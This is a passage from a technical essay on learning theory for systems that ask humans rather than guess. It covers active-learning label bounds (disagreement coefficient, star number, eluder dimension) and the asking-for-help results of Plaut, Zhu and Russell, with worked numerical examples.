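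The coefficient θ also gives an estimate of how many labels the learner needs. Balcan and colleagues describe the noise-free procedure, which Cohn, Atlas and Ladner introduced. The learner runs enumeration on random inputs and asks only about those in the region where the surviving rules disagree. Halving the error from r takes roughly d/r random inputs, where d is now the VC dimension, and at most a fraction θr of them fall in that region. Each halving therefore takes about θd labels, and reaching error ε requires about θd log(1/ε), ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011) develops the analysis first for noise-free labels and then for noisy ones.

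θ depends on the distribution of inputs and on the correct rule. If the lines on the circle all have to pass through its centre, none of them can slice off a small arc, and the learner can find the right angle by binary search. A designer who knows that "yes" and "no" are both common therefore has an easier problem than one who suspects a rare exception.

Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, replaced θ with the star number 𝔰, which depends on H alone. It is the largest s for which there are a central rule h₀ and inputs x₁, …, xₛ such that, for each input, H contains a rule that disagrees with h₀ on that input and on none of the others. They proved that 𝔰 equals the worst value θ can take over all input distributions, and that several other measures in the literature have the same worst value.

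Thresholds have a star number of 2. Moving the cut-off can flip the nearest input on either side alone, but it can't flip a third input further out without also flipping the nearer one on that side. The star number separates thresholds from singletons, which looked equally hard in the KWIK setting. Over 30 bits, both classes have a VC dimension of 1 and can force a learner that never guesses to ask 2³⁰ − 1 questions, but singletons have a star number of 2³⁰ − 1.

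Hanneke and Yang's result for the realizable case holds for any ε below 1/9 and δ below 1/3. Writing Λ for the number of labels that the best learner needs against the worst distribution and the worst rule in H, it is:

max{ min{𝔰, 1/ε}, d, Log(min{1/ε, |H|}) } ≲ Λ ≲ min{ 𝔰, d/ε, 𝔰d/Log(𝔰) } · Log(1/ε)

Log(x) is the larger of 1 and the natural logarithm of x, and ≲ means "at most, up to a fixed constant factor". The 1/ε on the left comes from checking arcs one by one, and the logarithm there comes from the information bound. With ε = 1%, the values for thresholds are 4.6 on the left and 9.2 on the right. For lines in a plane, which have a VC dimension of 3 and an infinite star number, the values are 100 and about 1,400.

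The number of labels needed grows only with log(1/ε) when the star number is finite, but at least in proportion to 1/ε when it is infinite. Many common classes have an infinite star number, and Hanneke and Yang list intervals on a line, axis-aligned rectangles, and linear separators in two or more dimensions. Classes with a finite star number tend to be narrow. One example is the class of decision stumps, which apply a threshold to a single feature. *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data* (2025) gives its star number as 2d for d features.

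Ruling out small exceptions can move a class from one group to the other. If intervals on the range from 0 to 1 must have a width of at least w, Hanneke and Yang show that the star number lies between 2/w and 2/w + 2, both rounded down. A minimum width of 0.1 gives a star number between 20 and 22. An ambiguity-flagging learner would therefore benefit most from the assumption that the intended concept has no tiny special cases, but that assumption is hard to justify for human goals.

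*Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (2025) considers a learner that must work at several sites, meeting its error target on each of k input distributions. For some classes H, a learner that outputs a single rule from H needs on the order of kθ labels, even when the labels are noise-free and the disagreement coefficient is at most θ on every distribution. With ten sites and a coefficient of 100, that is about 1,000 labels, ignoring constant factors.

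*Activized Learning* (Hanneke, 2012) proves that without noise, for any class of finite VC dimension, any passive learner can be converted into an active one that asymptotically needs strictly fewer labels for every nontrivial rule and distribution. The theorem is consistent with these lower bounds because it fixes the rule first and then shrinks ε. If the exceptional arc covers 5% of the circle, a learner can find it with about 20 random questions and then locate its two ends by binary search, however small ε gets. If there is no exceptional arc, a learner that guesses "yes" everywhere is right from the start, but it can't know that until it has checked the arcs. An ambiguity-flagging learner has to know whether its evidence settles a case, so it must ask enough questions to check its rule as well as learn it.

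### Noisy answers and missing rules

Binary search is brittle because one wrong answer makes the learner permanently discard the half of the range that contains the true cut-off. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that 20 answers are all correct is only 12%.

Independent errors are easy to correct. Asking nine people each question and taking the majority answer reduces the chance of any wrong step in the whole search to about 2%, and requires 180 answers. For noise of this type, where the answer to every input is wrong with probability at most β, Hanneke and Yang's upper bound grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2β)², ignoring logarithms. That factor is 1.6 for β = 10% and 25 for β = 40%.

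Agnostic analysis assumes much less, only that the best rule in H is wrong on a share ν of inputs. The errors can fall anywhere, and the learner must find a rule whose error is at most ν + ε. An average error of 10% could then mean that answers are slightly unreliable everywhere, or that answers on a fifth of inputs are close to coin tosses. The second case takes far more questions to handle.

To see why, suppose two rules disagree on 21% of inputs and are both correct on the rest. On the disputed inputs, the answers favour one rule 52.4% of the time. That rule is wrong on 47.6% of the disputed inputs, or 10% of all inputs, so ν = 0.1. The other rule is wrong on 11% of all inputs. A learner with ε just under 0.01 has to find out which rule is better, but each useful answer has only a 52.4% chance of favouring the better one. Distinguishing 52.4% from 47.6% with 95% reliability takes a majority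 vote over about 1,200 answers. If ε falls to 0.001, the margin above 50% falls to about a quarter of a percentage point and the vote needs about 109,000 answers.

In general, the coin's bias is about ε/(4ν), and the number of tosses needed to detect a bias is proportional to one over the bias squared. The learner therefore needs on the order of ν²/ε² answers, a lower bound that Balcan and colleagues credit to Kääriäinen. If the disputed area consists of d separate patches, each with its own coin, the learner has to settle most of them, and the bound becomes dν²/ε². Price and Zhou credit this version to Kääriäinen and to Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023).

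*Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) applies the coin argument to decision stumps and derives a lower bound of order ln(1/δ)/ε² for any active learner. Here ε is a proportion of the best achievable error ν, so the permitted excess error is εν. Substituting εν for ε in the older result turns ν²/ε² into 1/ε², which agrees with the new bound.

All of this applies even if the person answers consistently. In the earlier example where the person wanted tanks that are hard to spot, the answers were consistent, but H had no rule for them. A consistent pattern that no rule in H can express may look like noise to the learner. The one difference is that repeating a question about the same photograph then yields nothing new. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) leaves active learning with such fixed labels to future work, but observes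 that for a class of two rules, the number of questions has a limit that doesn't grow as ε shrinks.

Balcan and colleagues built the first active learner that tolerates any pattern of noise, A² ("Agnostic Active"). It asks about random inputs from the region of disagreement and keeps upper and lower estimates of each rule's error. It drops a rule only when the rule's lower estimate exceeds another rule's upper estimate, so no single answer can eliminate the best rule. For thresholds, *Active Learning* gives the label count of A² as order log(1/ε) when ν is below ε/16, and order ν²/ε² when ν is above ε. Noise therefore requires many more labels when the operator wants the excess error to be small compared with the best rule's error.

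For general classes, Hanneke and Yang give these agnostic bounds, where polylog stands for a power of the logarithm:

(ν²/ε²)(d + Log(1/δ)) + min{𝔰, 1/ε} ≲ Λ ≲ min{𝔰, 1/(ν + ε)} · (ν²/ε² + 1) · d · polylog(1/(εδ))

For lines in a plane with ν = 0.1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 4%, the left side is about 720 and the right side is about 2,750 before the polylog factor. Much of the gap comes from the factor 1/(ν + ε), which is about 9 here. Hanneke and Yang could remove this factor when the ideal classifier belongs to H and only the labels are noisy. They called it a "fascinating open question" whether anyone could remove it in the fully agnostic case.

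Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, proved that for every class, active learning can improve on the leading term of passive learning's label count, which is of order dν/ε², by a factor proportional to ν. In the two-rule example, the saving comes from labelling only the disputed inputs. These make up 21% of random inputs, so a passive learner needs about 5,700 labels to collect the 1,200 useful ones. *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) describes the 2025 proof as adaptively isolating regions according to how variable their labels are.

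An active learner can thus save many questions even on classes with an infinite star number, as long as ν is small but not negligible. At ν = 10%, the leading term shrinks roughly tenfold. When ν falls below about √ε, the term min{𝔰, 1/ε} limits the saving. This term covers the questions needed to check for rare exceptions, and no algorithm can remove it.

### Doing as well as possible on the inputs at hand

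Star-number bounds describe the worst distribution for a class, but a learner with many unlabelled inputs can observe its actual distribution. Price and Zhou give an example with N rules where this matters. On N of the inputs, the labels encode a rule's number in unary, so an answer usually eliminates only one rule. On another log₂N inputs, the labels encode the number in binary, so each answer eliminates half of the remaining rules. A learner that identifies the binary inputs and asks about those needs ten questions when N = 1,024. Methods based on the disagreement coefficient treat all the disputed inputs alike and need on the order of N/log₂N questions, or about 100.

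Without noise, Dasgupta's greedy method handles such cases. It asks the question that splits the surviving rules most evenly, and if any method can identify the rule in m questions, the greedy one does so in on the order of m log|H| questions. Price and Zhou extended this to agnostic learning, provided ε is at least a constant multiple of ν. Their algorithm gives every rule a weight, and a rule that disagrees with an answer loses about 18% of its weight instead of being eliminated. It also picks its question at random from many informative inputs, because an adversary could corrupt the answer to a single predictable question.

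With 2³⁰ rules, the factor of log₂|H| is 30, so a task that an ideal learner finishes in 50 questions could take 1,500, ignoring constant factors. Price and Zhou prove that guaranteeing anything better than a constant fraction of this factor is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm is likely to do it. Their algorithm assumes that the learner knows the input distribution and can ask about any input. Its running time is polynomial in the number of rules, which makes it too slow for most classes with a billion members or more.

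### Never guessing on random inputs

On a random stream, the threshold learner needed at most about 29 questions on average and made no errors. Random inputs alone might therefore let learners meet the KWIK standard with few questions, without accepting a small error.

Rivest and Sloan studied this combination in the late 1980s as "reliable and probably useful" learning. Their learner sees random inputs and must never give a wrong answer, but it may answer "I don't know" on a share ε of them, so ε is a permitted flag rate. Hopkins and colleagues recount that researchers had mostly abandoned the model by the early 1990s, after Kivinen proved that even rectangles require exponentially many samples under a uniform distribution. El-Yaniv and Wiener later revived it as "perfect selective classification".

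Rectangles are difficult partly because the intended rectangle may be so small that no sampled input falls inside it. Every answer is then "no", and any new input might be inside the rectangle, so the learner has to flag all new inputs.

Linear separators fail for a different reason. Suppose the inputs fill a ball in d dimensions and every answer so far is "yes". The learner can be sure of the answer for a new input only if it lies within the convex hull of the labelled ones (the smallest shape without dents that contains them all), because for any point outside the hull, some separator divides it from all the labelled inputs. In one dimension, the hull of a few dozen random points covers nearly the whole range. In 30 dimensions, 79% of the ball's volume lies in the outer 5% of its radius, and covering that shell takes an enormous number of points.

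Hopkins and colleagues calculate that the number of random labels needed grows as (1/ε)^((d+1)/2), where ε is the flag rate, ignoring logarithmic factors and factors that depend on d. Choosing the inputs barely helps, since the learner still needs at least on the order of (1/ε)^((d−1)/2) labels. For a flag rate of 10% in 11 dimensions, these formulas give a million random labels or at least 100,000 chosen ones. In 31 dimensions, they give 10¹⁶ and at least 10¹⁵. The omitted factors could change these figures a lot, but the exponent still grows with d. A passive learner that never flags inputs and may be wrong on 10% of them needs on the order of d/ε labels, where ε is now the error rate, or about 310 in 31 dimensions.

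## Theory: how the count grows with input dimension and richer hypotheses

Linear separators take that many labels even though their boundaries are known to be flat. A learner that can't assume its boundary has a known shape is worse off. If it assumes only that similar inputs have similar answers, it must ask about every input that isn't close enough to one it has already asked about.

### When an answer informs only nearby inputs

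Suppose each input is a point in an n-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and each answer holds for everything within distance r. Cutting every side into pieces of length r gives (1/r)ⁿ cells, which is roughly the number of answers the learner needs. With r = 0.1, that is 10 answers on a line, 100 on a square and 10¹⁰ in ten dimensions. A person giving one answer per second without stopping would need 317 years for the ten-dimensional case.

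The exact count depends on what "nearby" means. If an answer holds within a Euclidean distance of 0.1, it covers a ball of that radius, and covering the ten-dimensional cube takes at least 3.9 billion answers. If it instead holds wherever each coordinate is within 0.1, it covers a cube of side 0.2, and 5¹⁰ answers (9.8 million) are enough. Both counts grow exponentially with n.

This argument gives a KWIK bound for Lipschitz functions, whose output changes by at most L per unit of distance. A learner that needs accuracy ε can reuse the answer from any earlier input within ε/L and ask only when there is none. The inputs it asks about are all more than ε/L apart, and only about (L/ε)ⁿ such points fit in the cube. No learner that must be right everywhere can do much better. If every answer so far is zero and the next input is slightly more than ε/L from every input already asked about, the function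 could have a small peak there or an equally deep trough, and no prediction is within ε of both. Letting the learner choose its inputs doesn't help much, because any gap it leaves could contain a peak.

### An agent that asks a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, apply this kind of argument to a system whose mistakes may be irreparable. An agent receives T inputs one at a time, and for each it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff of an action is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step, given that none has happened yet. "Catastrophe" covers any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error or a vehicle crash.

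The product of the payoffs is the chance of getting through all T steps safely. Regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's. This standard is severe, because a 95% chance of surviving a million steps allows an average risk of only about one in 20 million per step. Plaut, Zhu and Russell want both regret and the share of steps on which the agent queries the mentor to approach zero as T grows. The agent never sees its payoffs, because in practice people observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor, who may be imperfect.

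The agent can generalise from the mentor's answers because of an assumption called local generalization:

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

Here μ(x, a) is the payoff of action a on input x, and π(x) is the mentor's action on x. If L = 1 and the mentor has shown what to do on an input 0.01 away, copying that action reduces safety by at most one percentage point.

Whether this is plausible depends on how the system encodes its inputs. Compared pixel by pixel, a tank under cloud may be closer to an empty wood under cloud than to a tank in sunshine, so the answer for the wood would be a bad guide to the tank. A follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), discusses spots on X-rays. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot would be close in size but not in risk, and a good encoding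 would place them far apart. The agent has to measure how far a new input is from earlier queries, but it doesn't have to know the encoding or L.

Some assumption of this kind is necessary. If any departure from the mentor's action could be fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake, and Plaut, Zhu and Russell show that limited querying can't always guarantee that, even when the mentor's policy comes from a class of finite VC dimension.

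### Why having a mentor is not enough

Local generalization alone doesn't make the problem solvable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if an agent's queries grow more slowly than T, its worst-case regret tends to 1, so there are situations where the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is almost certain to cause one. This holds even when inputs are drawn uniformly from the range 0 to 1 and the agent knows L and the whole input sequence in advance.

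The proof divides the range into f equal sections and allows two actions. The environment can choose the correct action in each section independently, and that action always has a payoff of 1. The wrong action's payoff is also 1 at the section's edges but falls linearly to 1 − L/(2f) at the centre. The slope never exceeds L, so local generalization holds. A query in one section gives no information about any other, so the agent has to guess in every section where it hasn't asked.

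Suppose T = 1,000,000 and L = 1, and an agent has 1,000 queries to spread over 10,000 sections. At least 9,000 sections never get a query, and they contain about 900,000 inputs. The agent acts wrongly on about half of these. Each wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so the agent's chance of surviving all 450,000 is e^(−11.25), or about 1 in 77,000. If the agent has ten times as many queries, the environment can use 20,000 sections, and the chance of survival is still only around 4%.

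The environment can't use too many sections, because narrow sections make wrong actions nearly harmless. With T sections, an agent that was always wrong would still survive with probability at least about e^(−L/2), which is 61% for L = 1. The proof therefore uses far more sections than the agent has queries, but far fewer than T.

The cause is the richness of the mentor's possible policies, not high dimension, since these inputs have only one dimension. Any pattern of correct actions across the f sections is possible, so the VC dimension is f, which grows without bound as T grows.

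### The algorithm and its query bound

To get a positive result, Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume that the agent knows a restricted class of policies that includes the mentor's. This assumption has two versions. In the first, the class has finite VC dimension d and the inputs are "smooth", meaning no region is ever more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution. In the second, an adversary may pick the inputs, but the class has finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner.

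Their algorithm works roughly as follows:

1. Keep a weight for each policy in a finite list that approximates the class.
2. On each step, query the mentor with a fixed probability p, and lower the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
3. Otherwise, pick a policy at random in proportion to its weight and see what action it recommends.
4. Find the nearest stored input on which the mentor took that action. If it is beyond a set radius, query the mentor and store the answer. If not, take the action.

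The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes. Each mistaken action is still right for some input within the radius, so it adds a risk of at most L times the radius.

The expected number of queries is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), multiplied by (d/σ) log T + Dⁿ, where D is the largest distance between any two inputs. The 2025 paper lowers the exponent to (2n+1)/(2n+2). The table gives both powers of T for a million steps, with constants and all other factors dropped:

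| Input dimension n | Queries, 2024 bound | Queries, 2025 bound | Steps before the 2025 bound falls to 1% of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 32,000 | 10⁸ |
| 10 | 720,000 | 534,000 | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 966,000 | 934,000 | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

Most of these are the random queries in step 2. In ten dimensions, the 2024 algorithm uses a radius of about 0.27, because covering the space with a much smaller one would take far too many queries. Such a wide radius makes each mistake serious, so the agent must make very few. To learn the policy that well, it queries at random on about 72% of steps.

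The figures are upper limits for particular algorithms, so an agent may need fewer queries, and for some classes it needs almost none. Thresholds on a line, with inputs drawn uniformly at random, satisfy all the assumptions for n = 1 and d = 1. In that setting, the threshold learner described earlier asks fewer than 30 questions in a million steps and never errs. The 2024 algorithm asks about 100,000 because it queries at random, whether or not the plausible policies disagree.

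However, the factors I dropped can be very large. The diagonal of a ten-dimensional unit cube is √10, so Dⁿ alone can be 100,000. With that factor included, the bound exceeds T, so it doesn't rule out a query on every step. The safety guarantee also takes effect very slowly. Regret in the 2024 paper shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)), again ignoring other factors, and for n = 10 this reaches 1% only at T = 10⁴².

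The follow-up also covers environments in which an action can permanently change what the agent encounters later. The 2024 model compares the agent and mentor on the same inputs, so it wouldn't penalise the agent for actions that lead it into a bad situation. The 2025 model compares the total rewards each would earn by starting from the same place and following its own path. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues prove that the agent's average reward per step approaches the mentor's while its query rate approaches zero.

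They also call their bounds "only barely sublinear" when n is large, which they attribute to the number of queries needed to cover an n-dimensional space. An initial data set could cover much of that space instead. They point out that a 2012 regret bound by Ortner and Ryabko has the same exponent, although it assumes that every error is recoverable. This suggests to me that the growth with dimension comes mainly from relying on similarity, and much less from the threat of catastrophe. The algorithm also has to measure distances perfectly, which would require a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs that nobody has yet built.

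### The eluder dimension

The covering argument treats every distant input as unknown, but a learner with a restricted hypothesis class can often work out distant answers. The eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced, measures how often it can't. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) gives a version for yes/no rules. For each possible correct rule in H, consider the longest sequence of inputs such that, at every input, some rule in H agrees with the correct rule on all earlier inputs but disagrees on the current one. The eluder dimension of H is the largest of these lengths.

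For noise-free answers, the eluder dimension is exactly the KWIK count of a learner that must never err. Whenever the enumeration learner asks, at least one surviving rule disagrees with the correct one, so its questions form such a sequence. An adversary can present the longest such sequence, and then every careful learner has to ask each time. The eluder dimension therefore determines the KWIK count, which the VC dimension couldn't, and fills the gap that Li, Littman and Walsh identified in 2008, at least for noise-free yes/no rules. It is never larger than |X| or |H| − 1, the limits for memorization and enumeration.

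Two classes with the same number of rules can have very different eluder dimensions, as parity rules show. A parity rule uses some of the features and answers "yes" when an odd number of them are present. With 30 features there are 2³⁰ parity rules, as many as there are conjunctions of required features, and both classes have a VC dimension of 30. But Li, Foster and colleagues show that the eluder dimension is at most 30 for the parity rules and 2³⁰ − 1 for the conjunctions. A learner that knows the answers for a photograph with only a tank and one with only sun can work out the answer for a photograph with both if the rule is a parity rule, but not if it is a conjunction and both answers were "no".

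They also prove that a large eluder dimension can come from only two patterns. In the singleton pattern, which the star number measures, each of many rules differs from the correct one on a single input. In the threshold pattern, each rule agrees with the correct one up to some point in a sequence and disagrees from then on. If the longest patterns of both kinds have length at most k, the eluder dimension is at most 4ᵏ.

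The proof starts with a long sequence of inputs, each with its disagreeing rule. For any two inputs, the earlier input's rule is either right or wrong about the later input. Ramsey theory, the mathematics of unavoidable patterns, guarantees a large group of inputs in which all the pairs come out the same way. If the rules are always right about later inputs, the group is a singleton pattern, and if they are always wrong, it is a threshold pattern.

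Binary search or random inputs let the learner identify the threshold pattern with few questions, but the singleton pattern still takes many unless the learner may ignore rare exceptions.

For rules that output numbers, the definition requires agreement only to within a tolerance ε, rather than exact agreement. Weighted sums of n inputs have an eluder dimension of order n log(R/ε), where R is the maximum size of the weights. With 30 inputs, R = 2 and ε = 0.1, this is about 90, ignoring constant factors.

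### Small neural networks

Replacing a weighted sum with a ReLU unit, a standard building block of neural networks, makes the count exponential in the number of inputs. A ReLU unit adds a constant to the weighted sum and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Li, Foster and colleagues prove that a single ReLU unit with n inputs has an eluder dimension of at least (R/4ε)^(n/2). With 30 inputs, the unit has only one more adjustable number than the weighted sum (31 instead of 30), but for R = 2 and ε = 0.1 the bound is 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion.

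The difficulty comes from the flat part of the unit, where its output is zero. Inputs of length 1 form a sphere, and a unit can output zero over almost all of it and be positive only in a small cap around one direction. If the true function is zero everywhere, each answer rules out only the units whose caps contain the queried input, much as a "no" rules out only one singleton. The sphere has room for billions of directions that all lie outside one another's caps.

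Dong, Yang and Ma (2021), in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, independently proved a lower bound that grows as (1/ε)^(n−1). They also showed that finding the input with the highest output can take on the order of (1/ε)^(n−2) tries, even when each try reveals the exact output.

If the flat part has a slight slope, every answer again gives information about the weights. For a unit whose slope is 0.1 on one side and 1 on the other, the upper bound in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* is about 100 times the one for weighted sums, or roughly 9,000 for the same 30 inputs. Dong and colleagues point out that a network with two layers can combine a few sloping units to make an exactly flat one, so adding a second layer removes this advantage.

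They also found that a rich hypothesis class can make learning slow even when the true function is simple. In their example, the true function is a weighted sum, but the learner considers two-layer networks. A standard optimistic algorithm, which always tries whatever could be best according to some network it hasn't ruled out, needs exponentially many tries because each one eliminates only a tiny part of the class. An ambiguity-flagging learner with the same class would have a similar problem, since it can't treat a case as settled while an untested cap might still be there.

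### What makes the counts smaller

In 30 dimensions, a cap of the kind Dong and colleagues use contains fewer than one in 100 billion directions. A learner that only has to be right on average over evenly spread inputs can ignore a cap that small, so we can infer little about such a learner from exponential eluder dimensions.

*Interactive Machine Learning* notes that sets of neural networks are hard to analyse, and that rigorous label counts for active learning with them were largely missing as a result. Zhu and Nowak (2022), in *Active Learning with Neural Networks*, supplied some. They assume that the probability of a "yes" varies smoothly with the input, with α measuring how smoothly, and use β to measure how rarely that probability is close to one half. Their active learner reaches an excess error of ε with about

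θ · (1/ε)^((n+2α)/(α(1+β)))

labels, where θ is the disagreement coefficient. A lower bound of the same order, without θ, holds for every active learner.

With α = β = 1, n = 10 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives a million labels if θ and constants are left out. A passive learner needs about 3.2 million. In 30 dimensions, the formula gives 10¹⁶ labels and a passive learner needs 3.2 × 10¹⁶. Choosing which questions to ask saves the same factor of 3.2 in any dimension, so it does not slow the growth with n. Zhu and Nowak identify benign input distributions that keep θ small, but these distributions only let the learner achieve that saving, not a larger one.

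Stronger assumptions about the target reduce the count much more. If α rises to 10 in the ten-dimensional case, the formula gives 32 labels, although the constants it omits may depend on n. Zhu and Nowak also consider the Radon BV² space, a class of functions that suits networks with one hidden layer. For this class, the exponent is below 4/(1+β) in any dimension. With β = 1 and ε = 0.1, the count is about 59 labels in ten dimensions and 81 in 30 dimensions, again leaving out θ and the constants.

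Although the Radon BV² class includes ReLU units, the count is this low because these labels ensure only a small average error. To detect a unit that is active only in a tiny cap, ε has to be about as small as the cap's share of inputs, and (1/ε)² is then exponential in n as well.

Zhu and Nowak also let the learner abstain, for a penalty slightly below that of a random guess (0.49 compared with 0.5, for example). The number of labels then grows only as a power of log(1/ε), but it also depends on γ, the difference between the two penalties. They prove that any active learner may need γ^(−Ω(n)) labels even for a single ReLU unit, so the exponent still grows in proportion to n. Abstaining also moves some of the queries from before release to afterwards, when they suggest sending the hard cases to medical experts.

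Real inputs may also vary in fewer ways than their raw dimension suggests. If photographs with thousands of pixels differ along only three directions, covering them at r = 0.1 takes about 1,000 answers, because only inputs that occur need to be covered. But an input that needs a flag may well depart from the usual pattern.

Designers could deliberately reduce the dimension by using a pretrained representation, in which a network trained on other data converts each input into k numbers for the new learner to use. *Towards Understanding the Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning in Decision Process* (2025) gives a count of order k log(1/ε) for linear functions, which applies if the intended rule is a weighted sum of those k numbers. With k = 50 and ε = 1%, this is about 230 questions before constant factors, however many pixels the input has. But if the representation has discarded something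 people care about, H does not contain the right rule.

### Five classes compared

In the table below, n is the number of input features or, for thresholds, the number of bits. The example in the third column uses n = 30, L = 1 and R = 2, with accuracy 0.1 for rules that output numbers. Answers are noise-free in the second and third columns. In the fourth, the Lipschitz and neural-network entries are for noisy yes/no labels whose probabilities follow a function of that type. These entries use β = 1 and leave out θ and constants.

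| Class | Questions if never wrong, inputs in any order | Example | Labels if the learner chooses and accepts average error ε | What drives the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 2ⁿ − 1 | 1.07 billion | About log₂(1/ε) | Eluder dimension if an adversary orders the inputs; almost nothing otherwise |
| Conjunctions of required features | 2ⁿ − 1 | 1.07 billion | At most about 0.7n/ε | Eluder dimension, then the allowed error |
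| Linear functions | n | 30 | n, with exact answers | Number of weights |
| Lipschitz functions | About (L/ε)ⁿ | 10³⁰ | (1/ε)^((n+2)/2) | Input dimension, through covering |
| Neural networks (one ReLU unit; one hidden layer in the fourth column) | At least (R/4ε)^(n/2) | At least 30 billion | Less than (1/ε)² | Eluder dimension, through small caps that average error can ignore |

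## Theory: what reduces the number of questions

The largest counts in that table assume that the learner must never make a mistake, or that people only answer yes or no. A designer who relaxes these conditions, or who has good reason to think some rules are more likely than others, can sometimes reduce a million questions to a few dozen. Each relaxation has a drawback, and most weaken the protection against rare exceptions.

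### A budget of mistakes

Sayedi and colleagues allow the learner k mistakes and work out how few ⊥ outputs it then needs. With a class of 1,000,000 rules, enumeration can ask 999,999 questions. If one mistake is allowed, the learner can instead count, for each input, the surviving rules that give "yes" and those that give "no". If the smaller group has at least 1,000 rules, the learner outputs ⊥, and the answer removes at least 1,000 rules. Otherwise, it predicts the larger group's answer. If that prediction is wrong, fewer than 1,000 rules remain, and the learner switches to enumeration. It asks at most 1,000 questions before the mistake and fewer than 1,000 after it.

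Sayedi and colleagues compare this to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. Someone with one egg has to go up one floor at a time, because a break ends the search. A second egg makes it possible to skip floors, because it can be used to check the skipped ones if the first breaks. For 100 floors, 14 drops are always enough. The first is from floor 14, the next is 13 floors higher, then 12, and so on. Each step is one floor shorter to make up for the drop already used. In the learning problem, floors are rules, drops are questions and a broken egg is a mistake, so k mistakes correspond to k + 1 eggs. Shrinking the learner's threshold in the same way lowers the number of questions when one mistake is allowed from 2,000 to about √(2|H|), or 1,414. For k mistakes, the simpler version asks at most (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)) questions.

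Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, found the best possible trade-off for a deterministic learner. Their extended Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes and ⊥ outputs, added together, that an adversary can force on a learner that never exceeds k mistakes. The optimal algorithm considers "yes", "no" and ⊥ in turn, computes the dimension of the rules that would remain in the worst case, and picks the output that makes this smallest. For thresholds, the dimension is the largest t for which

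C(t, 0) + C(t, 1) + … + C(t, k + 1) ≤ |H|

where C(t, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from t. No other class with the same number of rules has a higher dimension. For a million rules, the figures are:

| Mistakes allowed | Most ⊥ outputs, Sayedi and colleagues | Most mistakes and ⊥ outputs together, optimal algorithm on thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 | 999,999 |
| 1 | About 1,414 | 1,413 |
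| 2 | 300 | 181 |
| 3 | 126 | 70 |
| 5 | 60 | 31 |

Allowing the learner one mistake instead of none cuts the number of questions by more than 99.8%, because the learner guesses only when a wrong guess would eliminate almost every rule.

Neither algorithm is practical for very large classes, but Sayedi and colleagues give a fast one for "or" rules that also works for the conjunctions in the tank example. The learner sorts features into required, optional and unsettled. If a photograph has every required feature and lacks exactly one unsettled feature, the learner asks, and the answer settles that feature. If the photograph lacks two or more unsettled features, the learner predicts "no". If that prediction is wrong, none of the missing features is required, so each mistake settles at least two features. With 30 features and M mistakes, the learner asks at most 30 − 2M questions, while a learner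 that never guesses could need over a billion.

For some classes, allowing slightly too few mistakes does not reduce the number of questions. Suppose the answer is "yes" everywhere except on up to three isolated inputs, out of an unlimited number. Zhang and Chaudhuri show that a learner allowed two mistakes may have to ask without limit, while one allowed three needs no questions. There is a similar threshold when the right rule is missing from H but differs from some member on at most l inputs. If the learner is allowed fewer than l mistakes, the number of questions can be unlimited even if H has a single rule. If it is allowed k mistakes, with k at least l, the number is at most e(k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1−l)). For a million rules and two exceptions, this bound is about 10,900 questions with three mistakes allowed and 516 with five.

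These results also assume that the learner learns the right answer after every prediction. A deployed system often gets an answer only when it asks, so its mistakes can go unnoticed. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) analyses this case. Its learner keeps only the classifiers that no answer has contradicted. When these disagree, it abstains and asks with a fixed probability, and otherwise guesses. Over T inputs, it makes on the order of T^μ mistakes and T^(1−μ) more abstentions than the best error-free classifier in its class, where the designer picks μ between 0 and 1. No method can improve both exponents. Over a million inputs, that could mean 1,000 mistakes and 1,000 extra questions, or 32 mistakes and 32,000 extra questions, ignoring factors that depend on the class.

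*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) proves a similar limit for streams where an adversary inserts corrupted inputs. Some adversary can force any learner to make on the order of T^α errors or T^(1−α) needless abstentions.

### When one mistake is too many

The one mistake these bounds permit could be a catastrophe, which the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines in *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) as an event so bad that we aren't willing to let it happen even once. The bounds allow an adversary to choose the inputs, so the adversary can also choose where the mistake falls.

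The learner could confine its mistakes to low-stakes inputs. It would guess freely on those, and on the rest it would ask whenever any surviving rules disagreed. If one rule governs both kinds of input, mistakes on low-stakes inputs also reduce the number of questions about high-stakes ones. But if every informative input is high-stakes, allowing mistakes on the others doesn't help, and the worst case is again 999,999 questions.

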